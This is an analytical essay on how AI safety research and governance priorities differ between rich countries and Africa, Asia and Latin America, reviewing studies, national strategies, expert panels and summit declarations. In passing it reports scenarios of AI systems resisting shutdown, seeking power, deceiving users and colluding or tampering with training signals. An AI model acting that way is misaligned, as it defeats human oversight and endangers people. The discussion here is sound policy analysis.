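Safety and ethics research can divide the work well only if each field learns from the other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) checked for this in 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and 95.4% scored low on both. These scores are not very reliable. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, agreement started at a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

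Safety and ethics papers both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and how a system can learn human values. Labour conditions, management by algorithm and data collection without consent are largely ethics topics, as are research methods that involve the people affected. Topics such as collusion between AI agents and tampering with the signals that train them are largely confined to safety research.

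In the co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, the figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one field appears to leave out every author with keywords from both, about half of the network. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' within ethics. For each link between the fields, there are then 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so the share of all links that stay within one field is:

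(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so the figure cannot include links to authors who work on both fields. The separation among the remaining specialists is real, because random pairing would keep only about half of the links within one field.

Roytburg and Miller's other measures suggest a milder divide. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers. They also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile, because 88.1% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure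 was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this fragility is a feature of the network as a whole.

Many authors have worked on both safety and ethics, but few papers discuss the two together. A safety researcher could spend a whole career on conference papers without having to address what ethics papers have found about people.

### What company laboratories publish

Companies strongly influence which safety topics other researchers read about. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this research than any of the six universities. The companies mostly studied alignment and how to test models before release, while research on ethics and bias came overwhelmingly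 from the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers from these institutions for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and universities published 53, by fractional counting. Factual and coding errors made up a larger share of company papers than of university papers. Companies published 24 papers on these errors and universities published 28, but the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

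These totals are probably too low. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper about diagnosing patients that used none of them. But even if the true totals were several times higher, most papers would not cover any of these subjects.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk, which are both plausible causes, but the study tests neither. They also discuss a more practical reason, which is that companies keep the records of how people use their systems and rarely let outsiders see them. Researchers in rich and poor countries have much the same problem here, so better access to these records would help both.

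### Why this evidence can't show an effect of location

Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities published on different topics, even though almost all the institutions they studied were American. If most company laboratories are in rich countries, researchers comparing regions could mistake the influence of the employer for the influence of the region.

The same doubt applies to the modest differences in topic between countries that Shrestha and colleagues found in research on bias. A better test could add authors' institutions to Silva's labels and compare safety papers by Indian and American computer scientists at the same conference. Following researchers who move between countries would be better still, because their training stays the same while their location changes.

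Conference papers are an imperfect guide to what researchers want to study, because every accepted paper has satisfied similar reviewers. A Kenyan researcher who wants a paper at NeurIPS has reason to attack a language model and report automated metrics, even if she would rather study how a local hospital uses it. If her papers resemble other researchers' work, it may be because she knows what gets accepted.

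Regional conferences might show more of the difference in research agendas between regions. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) analyses BRACIS, a Brazilian AI conference where most papers are in Portuguese, and its list of topics includes ethics, fairness and explainability. The conference counts above don't include BRACIS. Comparing the same Brazilian researchers' papers at BRACIS and NeurIPS would help show how much the audience affects the choice of topic.

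### The case that work on models helps everyone

Even if safety research concentrates on models because a few rich countries set the agenda, this might not matter much, since people in Kenya and California often use the same models. If a laboratory in San Francisco finds a way to stop a model from deceiving its users, Kenyans who use that model also benefit.

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI safety. Companies tend to underinvest in safety because they pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit. But a powerful state may pay for safety out of self-interest, and other countries then benefit whether or not they contribute. So it would make sense for a country with a small research budget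 to let rich countries pay for work on models and spend its own money on problems nobody else will solve.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, competitors that share safety information because an accident anywhere hurts everyone. *Position* (2025) makes a technical version of this argument. It proposes that companies release a small, open "analog" of each frontier model, and argues that a test or safeguard that works on the analog would also work on larger models of the same family. If that is right, researchers anywhere, even those without much computing power, could make discoveries that are useful worldwide.

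The argument works better for some topics than for others. Interpretability research probably applies across regions, since a method for detecting deception inside a model should be useful wherever people run that model. Red-teaming depends on which attacks people think of and which languages they try. Alignment training depends on people's judgements of what a good answer is, which may differ from place to place. Red-teaming and alignment training together make up 38% of Silva's safety papers, slightly more than interpretability.

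Direct evidence also shows that safeguards can help some users and harm others. Silva lists papers which found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, although the safeguards themselves caused the harm. Since safeguards can fail for one group of English speakers in the country where many of these models are made, it is risky to assume that they work equally well in Hausa or Quechua.

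*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that what benefits the public in one country may not benefit the public in another. Even an open model is of little use to people who lack the data, computers and expertise to run it. Blomquist and colleagues add that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and countries that mainly use it can leave decisions about safety to a few governments and companies.

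Research on models alone also leaves some questions unanswered, whoever funds it. A hospital in Accra needs a model that doesn't deceive its doctors, and research done in California can help with that. But the hospital also needs to know whether its doctors notice the model's mistakes and whether the model works for their patients. Answering those questions requires studying the system in use, and fewer than 1% of safety papers draw on a deployed system anywhere in the world.

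## Priorities stated by researchers and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America

In Africa, Asia and Latin America, researchers mostly want work on harms that have already begun, while governments talk mainly about economic growth. The public in several of these countries trusts AI more than people in rich countries do. Unlike AI safety papers at conferences, these stated priorities don't have to pass reviewers. They are weaker evidence than budgets, but they show what people might ask for if funding were available.

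### An agenda from African researchers

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun and colleagues set out the main AI risks on the continent and a plan for dealing with them. They took their three risk categories from the 2025 International AI Safety Report and added African examples.

| Category | Risks on the list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance and election interference; manipulation of public opinion; foreign influence; military and terrorist use; cybercrime; abuse of women and girls | Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams |
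| Malfunction | Unreliable systems; bias | Power cuts could interrupt a medical tool in the middle of a diagnosis |
| Systemic risks | Job losses; environmental damage | A chatbot at the telecoms company MTN has taken over work from call-centre staff |

Segun and colleagues use the same categories as the international report, but some of the contents differ. The international report treats loss of control as a malfunction and also covers biological attacks, according to *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025). Segun and colleagues put loss of control under malicious use, and their examples are of armed groups hijacking military AI. They list neither biological weapons nor AI that escapes its developers' control.

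Some of the evidence for the list is indirect. Segun and colleagues mention the false rumours that led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2020. The attacks show that disinformation there can be deadly, but the rumours spread before today's generative AI existed, so they don't show how much worse AI makes it. In a more direct case, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election, though nobody knows whether these changed any votes.

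Only 26.8% of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability", according to the paper's summary. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. Its researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors, and found at least one of these in 11 of the 41 African countries.

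A country could therefore count as active because of a single university or charity, even if its government had done nothing. The standard for governments was also low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and part of that evidence is a plan saying that a future AI strategy should make systems safe. On the other hand, the data cover November 2021 to November 2023, so they miss the African Union's continental AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework, both from 2024. The figure is best read as a rough measure of visible activity in that period, not of how many governments care about safety.

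Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Base AI governance on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test locally built models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach people about AI through schools, online courses and public campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for more than 25 African languages.
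5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute and the early-warning system would produce most of the new research. The system would scan social media, messages and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Oromo, and alert journalists and the authorities. A government could also use it to find its critics. Segun and colleagues know this danger, since they report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access to delete posts, but they don't explain who would control the system.

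The proposed institute may already have a forerunner in an African hub on AI safety. AI4D, a research programme with Canadian and British funding, announced the hub in *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, which quotes a British official who hopes the hub will become a "centre of gravity for African-led research".

A small group of people wrote much of the African work on AI safety. Cecil Abungu, Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek all worked on the African agenda and also wrote several of the other papers discussed below, so agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation. A researcher in Senegal or Egypt might list different priorities.

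### What African governments emphasise

African governments put development first, according to Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the African Union's AI strategy and the national strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries (the paper's introduction says twelve, but it lists thirteen).

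Iluobe and Selvan rated each country's documents for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and also rated the strategies for institutional detail. They distinguished "proximate" safety, which covers near-term problems such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety. Structural safety covers the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic oversight, and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

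All fourteen strategies were rated high for development. So were the speeches and statements of every government except Morocco's, which were rated medium. The ratings for safety vary much more:

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
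| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | – |
| Uganda | – | Low |

Seven of the thirteen national strategies are rated medium or higher for safety, so African governments do pay attention to the subject, but ministers seem to give it less attention when they speak in public. Of the nine countries with both ratings, four have a lower rating for speeches and statements than for their strategy, and only South Africa has a higher one. Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments often promise more in their strategies than they can carry out, which would fit this pattern.

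The finding that development comes first is believable but not very surprising, because governments write AI strategies largely to promote AI. Iluobe and Selvan rated only African countries and acknowledge that putting adoption before governance is common elsewhere, so their study can't show that African governments care less about safety than others do. The ratings for speeches and statements rest on about three documents per government, and the researchers report no test of whether another reader would have given the same ratings.

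Where governments do discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They rarely discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy names data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems. Both are close to Iluobe and Selvan's definition of structural risk, so they go too far in concluding that existing policies seem to give such risks "no attention at all". According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, made similar points at a discussion in February 2026, warning about AI systems that make Africa dependent and companies that take African data while the value builds up elsewhere.

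Wiaterek and colleagues write that safety and security are "background issues" for many African countries, far behind using AI for growth. They want the Africa AI Council, which African leaders endorsed in April 2025, to set up an expert group to change this. But the Council's purpose is to help African economies use AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation.

### Latin America, Asia and the islands

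For other regions, the Brookings series *AI Safety and the Global Majority* collects the views of individual experts. Brookings created it to "counter Western-centric assumptions", so it probably attracted people who already thought that mainstream AI safety was too narrow. Five contributors spoke at a Brookings webinar, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), each on behalf of a whole region. Their arguments are useful, but one person can't establish what a region thinks.

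Speaking about Latin America, Maia Levy Daniel said that "AI safety" has no perfect translation in Spanish because the usual word, *seguridad*, means both safety and security. She described a debate that covers bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight but includes little detail on what companies should have to do. In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) adds regional concerns about misleading answers from AI models in Spanish and about the use of people's data for training in countries where privacy law is weaker than in Europe.

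Most Latin American AI bills follow the European Union's AI Act, so they are a poor guide to what the region's governments would choose for themselves. Like the Act, they sort AI systems by level of risk and give each level its own obligations. Levy Daniel finds most of the bills vague. For example, one Costa Rican bill, which ChatGPT wrote, requires regular audits of algorithms without explaining how to do them. She makes an exception for Brazil's bill, which followed three years of discussion and sets out a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's effects. She prefers laws based on rights, because a law based on risk can allow some harm to people's rights as long as a company meets the requirements.

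In *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms*, the economist Levy Yeyati argues that the region must write its own rules instead of copying others, or become "a regulatory colony of Silicon Valley and Brussels". He says AI is already affecting jobs, public services and elections, and mentions fake audio of politicians that circulated during a vote in Buenos Aires. His argument about sovereignty does not settle what the rules should contain, so people who disagree about that can still support it.

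In *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*, the engineer Ramlal (2025) puts language near the top of the Caribbean's AI safety priorities. Creole languages often have no standard spelling and little digital text, so AI systems can misread them and safeguards may fail. Ramlal also worries about who controls Caribbean data, and about chatbots replacing workers in call centres, a major source of jobs in the region. He would include economic resilience and stopping the emigration of skilled people in AI safety. These are real problems, but a definition this broad covers much of ordinary development policy and gives funders little help in choosing between projects.

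Jam Kraprayoon, speaking about Southeast Asia, was the most concerned of the five about criminals using frontier AI. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already employ hundreds of thousands of people, and AI could help them with voice cloning and automated phishing. Kraprayoon wants researchers to base tests of frontier models on how these gangs operate. He also wants safeguards that work in the region's languages and cheaper access to defensive tools.

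He found no shared idea of AI safety in the region's draft laws, though child protection came up often. The policymakers he heard from seemed mainly worried about missing the "gold rush" in AI.

Kraprayoon works mainly on national security, which may explain his choice of topic better than his region does. The other speakers' topics may also reflect their fields more than their regions.

India's government presents its AI aims mainly as spreading the technology's benefits. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (2025), Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan describe Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of "democratizing AI" to solve practical problems, and a "techno-legal" approach that combines regulation with technical tools. They also credit India with promoting digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as payments) that has safety built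 in from the start.

Wiaterek and colleagues wrote before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and hoped India would use it to renew attention to the risks of advanced AI, so their description is sympathetic. It also covers how India wants to build and govern AI, which is a separate question from what safety research India wants.

### What the public thinks

The public in several large developing countries seems more relaxed about AI than the researchers who write about those countries. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. People who feared some of the risks were still excited and optimistic. In Brazil, trust in AI was much higher than understanding of it.

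Abungu and colleagues think this trust makes people easier for AI systems to manipulate. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan attribute it to the practical benefits people have seen, and treat it as an advantage because people who trust a technology adopt it sooner. Both views could be right. Whether the trust is a weakness depends on how reliable the systems are, which a survey of attitudes can't measure.

The surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite date from 2022 to 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. They measured trust and optimism but didn't ask people to rank their fears, so they don't show whether Brazilians worry more about losing their jobs or about fake videos. A funder who wanted to follow public opinion would need to ask that question directly and reach people who rarely go online.

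### Catastrophic risk and present harm

The sharpest disagreement is over whether catastrophic risk belongs on these agendas. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia who spoke about Oceania at the Brookings webinar, called the AI safety movement a "technological theology" that ignores present harm while chasing undefined futures. He was referring to data centres that use scarce water and power, and companies that take Indigenous people's language and knowledge without their consent. When he said that "the very idea of safety has been colonized", he was objecting to who has authority over safety as well as which harms get attention, since a community that has lost its water has no say if safety means only controlling future machines.

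Grace Chege, a Kenyan researcher who spoke about Africa at the same webinar, is concerned about frontier AI but raised a problem that strengthens this case. African researchers depend on companies in rich countries to release their models, and governments that fear misuse or foreign rivals may push those companies to keep the most advanced ones closed. Keeping models closed to prevent a catastrophe could then make it harder for Africans to study the systems that people around them use.

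Abungu and colleagues argue that the Global South, from which they exclude China and Singapore, is especially exposed to "highly capable AI". By this they mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years, which now looks cautious. They describe six dangers:

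- **Poverty.** Many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour. If AI does the work for less, companies in rich countries can bring it home.
- **War.** Autonomous weapons would let small groups carry out large attacks, and many of the world's armed conflicts are in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.
- **Dictatorship.** AI makes surveillance cheap, and a machine is less likely than a soldier to refuse an order out of conscience.
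- **Manipulation.** Systems that know a user well and talk like a friend could change what people believe.
- **Cultural subordination.** Training data and human feedback steer models towards Western values, and Abungu and colleagues doubt that later training on local data can undo this.
- **Mass death.** A system with the wrong goals could resist being shut down, seek power and, at worst, cause human extinction.

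Some critics argue that armed groups in poor countries won't have the skills or computers to use advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign powers often supply such groups, as several states have reportedly done with drones in Sudan, and that prices usually fall.

The first five dangers are larger versions of harms that people already report, and each is worse where institutions are weak, wars are common or people rely on exporting cheap labour. Extinction, by contrast, would affect rich and poor countries alike. Abungu and colleagues argue mainly that it would be unjust, because people could die from a technology built elsewhere, mostly for the benefit of others. That is a good reason for these countries to care about extinction, but it doesn't show that they are more exposed to it.

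Countries exposed to a risk may also be unable to reduce it. Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws would help much, since people can reach foreign AI systems through virtual private networks and the data centres may be abroad. They conclude that governments should try to influence AI while companies are still developing it, by appointing expert groups and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had earlier examined the question of influence in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). The youth advocacy group Encode Justice (2025) suggests that countries outside an international agreement could have leverage because companies could escape the agreement by moving to them. This gives a country some bargaining power if companies would actually move there, which is more likely for Brazil or India than for Malawi.

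The African strategies and speeches that Iluobe and Selvan read barely mention losing control of AI, so concern about catastrophic risk can't be what takes attention away from present harm in them. Optimism about growth better explains what they neglect. The claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present harm therefore has less support than critics of the focus on catastrophic risk suggest.

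The AI summits also offer a rough test of whether worries about catastrophe crowd out attention to present harms. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, concentrated on frontier AI. By the Paris summit of 2025, innovation had replaced that focus, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. The Africa summit in Kigali that year was also optimistic and paid less attention to systemic risks. If worries about catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention as the worries receded, but innovation gained it instead. Three summits with different hosts don't prove much, but they suggest that the wish to adopt AI quickly draws attention away from both concerns.

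The critics have a stronger argument about who gets to define the problem. Someone can accept everything Abungu and colleagues say about exposure and still object if the people most exposed have no part in deciding which risks come first. Both sides could also support much of the same work. For example, a safeguard that works in Zulu would protect people from today's scams and make it harder for anyone to get help with a terrorist attack.

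### Can safety wait until countries are richer?

One explanation for African governments' priorities is that safety is a luxury good, which people buy after meeting their basic needs. A health minister who can't staff rural clinics has good reason not to hire AI testers. Iluobe and Selvan take this argument seriously but reject it. They say disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, and decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. They also think technology companies help to make safety look like an obstacle, but they cite only general research on the companies' influence and give no African example.

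The ratings of national strategies don't show richer countries paying more attention to safety, as they should if safety were a luxury. South Africa, the richest country per person in the sample, is rated only medium for safety, and Egypt is rated low, while the much poorer Ethiopia and Rwanda are rated medium-high. The ratings of speeches and statements fit the luxury claim better. Morocco and South Africa, the two richest of those ten countries, are among the top three, and Ethiopia and Uganda are among the bottom four. Income could still matter, since there are so few countries and the ratings are so coarse, but it clearly isn't the whole explanation.

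Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argue that neglecting safety can cost more than paying for it. In 2022 a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They also say that cybercrime cost African countries $4.12 billion in 2021, or 10% of GDP. Both figures can't be right, because the whole continent's GDP would then be about $41 billion, less than Kenya's alone. The Costa Rican case is stronger evidence. It shows how much damage an attack on a poorly defended government can do, and although it didn't involve AI, AI can make such attacks easier.

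Their positive example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which they say spread widely because people trusted its security. This is a good argument for making a product secure before selling it to millions of people, but a weaker one for spending public money on frontier model research, a public good that other countries may pay for.

The argument that safety is a luxury therefore holds for only some kinds of safety work. A poor country can leave expensive tests of frontier models to richer countries or share the cost with its neighbours, as Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo recommend for Africa. Kraprayoon said that several Southeast Asian countries were considering a similar network because they couldn't staff national institutes. But securing a government's own AI systems becomes urgent as soon as it starts using them, however poor the country is, and no foreign laboratory will do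 that work.

Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial", a claim that is harder to support. Argentina's government has encouraged light regulation to attract investors, and some rules surely do deter them. The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) recommends flexible rules that build in safeguards while promoting innovation. That is sensible, but regulators still have to decide what to do when a safeguard delays a useful product.

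### Where the regions disagree

Argentina's neighbour Brazil has favoured regulation. Levy Daniel doubts that regional agreements will last, because a new president can abandon them. A shared Latin American research agenda would face the same problem if it depended on governments.

The speakers at the Brookings webinar disagreed most openly about whether countries should own their computing power. Ramlal wanted every region to have "digital compute security", by analogy with energy security, because governments won't want foreigners to process sensitive data. Kereopa-Yorke agreed, arguing that the leading AI powers may not be reliable suppliers. He also argued that because people increasingly learn about the world through AI, a country that depends on foreign systems gives up some control over what its citizens believe.

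Kraprayoon was sceptical, arguing that data centres take years to build and chips improve quickly, so a country could end up with "zombie infrastructure" that is out of date when it opens. He asked whether AI is more like manufacturing, where countries such as Japan grew rich by building their own factories, or more like mRNA vaccines, which a few countries developed and the rest of the world could use. If AI is like the vaccines, a country that builds its own out of national pride might leave its people with an inferior product. He suggested keeping sensitive data in secure systems and negotiating access to computers abroad.

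The vaccine comparison can also support the other side, since Kraprayoon acknowledged that many countries could have received their doses sooner and more fairly. The choice depends largely on how likely foreign suppliers are to cut a country off, and on what the country would lose if they did. Independence could be hard on the Caribbean, where, according to Ramlal's essay, large computing centres would compete with farms and hospitals for power and water. He recommends research on models that need less computing power, which would be useful whether or not a country builds its own data centres.

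African researchers also differ over open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chege argues that wide access lets more people inspect AI systems and hold companies to account, and lets Africans build on models they could never afford to train. Segun and colleagues see the same benefits for local developers but warn that groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab could use open models for propaganda and to hide their identities. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by measuring how much open models help armed groups compared with the tools these groups already have.

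## Who writes the international research agendas

A priority stated in Nairobi or São Paulo is more likely to be researched if it appears in the documents that governments and funders consult. Three such documents came out in 2026: a list of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, an evidence review that began with the first AI summit, and a report from a new United Nations panel. People from the Global South hold a fair number of seats on the bodies that produced them, but some of those seats carry much less power than others.

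### Seats on three bodies

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets priorities for technical AI safety research. It came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors, including a steering committee of 14, come from 13 countries.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has an expert advisory panel and a team of 33 writers under its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report lists 29 countries and three organisations (the European Union, the OECD and the UN) that chose the panel's members. The United States is not on the list. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to do with the comments.

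The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, who are the authors of its first report.

| Region | Singapore steering committee | Safety report: countries on advisory panel | Safety report: writers | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| China | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other developing Asia | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
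| Europe and North America | 6 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 29 | 31 | 40 |

The table places the Singapore committee and the writers by employer, the advisory panel by nominating government, and the UN panel by nationality. It leaves out two writers who work independently.

By the UN's list of developing economies, the Global South has 8 of the 14 seats on the Singapore committee, 14 of the 29 countries on the advisory panel and 21 of the 40 seats on the UN panel. Without China and the high-income countries on that list, such as Singapore, Chile and the United Arab Emirates, it has no seats on the Singapore committee, 9 countries on the advisory panel and 15 seats on the UN panel. More than a third of the contributors to the Singapore Consensus outside the committee work at Chinese or Singaporean institutions. India's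 IT ministry and an Indian research group, Digital Futures Lab, also took part, but no Latin American institution did.

Counting by nationality also slightly overstates the Global South's representation on the UN panel. At least four of those 15 members work at universities in rich countries. Hoda Heidari, from Iran, is at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, and Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, is at Princeton. Rita Orji, from Nigeria, works in Canada, and Mennatallah El-Assady, from Egypt, works in Switzerland. They may well know things about their home countries that their colleagues don't, but their membership does little for laboratories in Dakar or Lagos.

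The safety report's writing team is the least international group in the table. Of the 31 writers with a named employer, 30 work for institutions in Europe or North America and one works for Concordia AI in Beijing. Those who commented on drafts were more varied, and included people from the African Centre for Technology Studies and two African technology companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala.

The three bodies also have people in common. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Several people who helped write the safety report contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Agreement between the documents is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it would be if separate groups had written them.

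### How the members got there and what they put first

The UN panel had the most open selection. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered a public call in late 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, weighing expertise, region, gender and government nominations, with at most two people of any nationality. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

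Choosing members from many countries brings politics into the selection. Ukraine abstained in the vote, and its representative objected that the Russian member had close links to Russian state institutions. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and the UN does not review their findings.

| Document | How people got their seats | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
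| Singapore Consensus | Took part in a process organised by Singapore | Misuse; open models; AI that resists oversight; autonomous agents; helping society withstand failures |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and organisations nominated the advisers; the chair leads the writers | Risks at the frontier: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs, human autonomy |
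| UN panel's report | Open call, then appointment by the General Assembly | Weak testing; concentration of AI in a few countries and firms; languages; national capacity; agents; information; human rights |

Only the Singapore Consensus is a research agenda in the strict sense. Its priorities are specific enough for a funder to use. On biological weapons, for example, it calls for "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models so that it is hard to train back in. It also covers harms that are not speculative, such as sexual images of children and chatbots that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs.

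The UN panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, but it doesn't rank research questions. The seven areas are productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of regulation, and effects on individuals and culture. The supply chain includes mining, data labelling and the disposal of old hardware, much of which happens in poorer countries.

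Four of the UN report's eight main findings concern who builds AI and who can benefit from it. The panel argues that access to a chatbot isn't enough if a country can't inspect the system, adapt it or influence how companies develop it. It cites an UNCTAD finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

### The network of AI safety institutes

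Governments also set research priorities through their AI safety institutes, which decide together how to test models. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

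Speakers in February 2026 called Kenya the network's only member from the Global South. Among these ten members, that is true if the Global South means low- and middle-income countries, but not by the UN's list, which includes Singapore, another member. India is on every list of Global South countries but was not a founding member, and its institute opened two months after the network began. If India joined, Kenya would no longer be the only Global South member under any definition.

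Singapore is involved in almost all of these efforts. It belongs to the network, nominated an adviser to the safety report, has a national on the UN panel and organised the Singapore Consensus. Counting it as part of the Global South makes international bodies look more representative without adding anyone from a poor country. Its role also shows that a country of about six million people can shape the global agenda by funding a meeting.

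### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits' official texts reflect their move away from catastrophic risk. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted how often each summit's declaration referred to "AI safety".

| Summit | Who signed | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
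| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | 0 |

The first two rows don't fit the explanation that safety disappeared because more countries joined. India and China both signed at Bletchley, while Singapore was the only Seoul signatory on the UN's list of developing economies, yet the two declarations used the phrase about equally often. The count then fell by more than half in Paris, where a rich country hosted the summit.

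Rich countries were changing their own language at the time. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither country signed the Paris statement. Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security, and the American vice president argued in his speech for more attention to AI's opportunities. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which referred to "secure and trusted" AI.

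Counting a phrase is also a crude way to measure what a declaration is about, because a document can deal with dangerous systems under the heading of security, and the counts aren't adjusted for length. The New Delhi declaration did call for research into security and for technical safeguards. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, one of seven, proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tests and tools for countries in the Global South.

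### What companies promised in New Delhi

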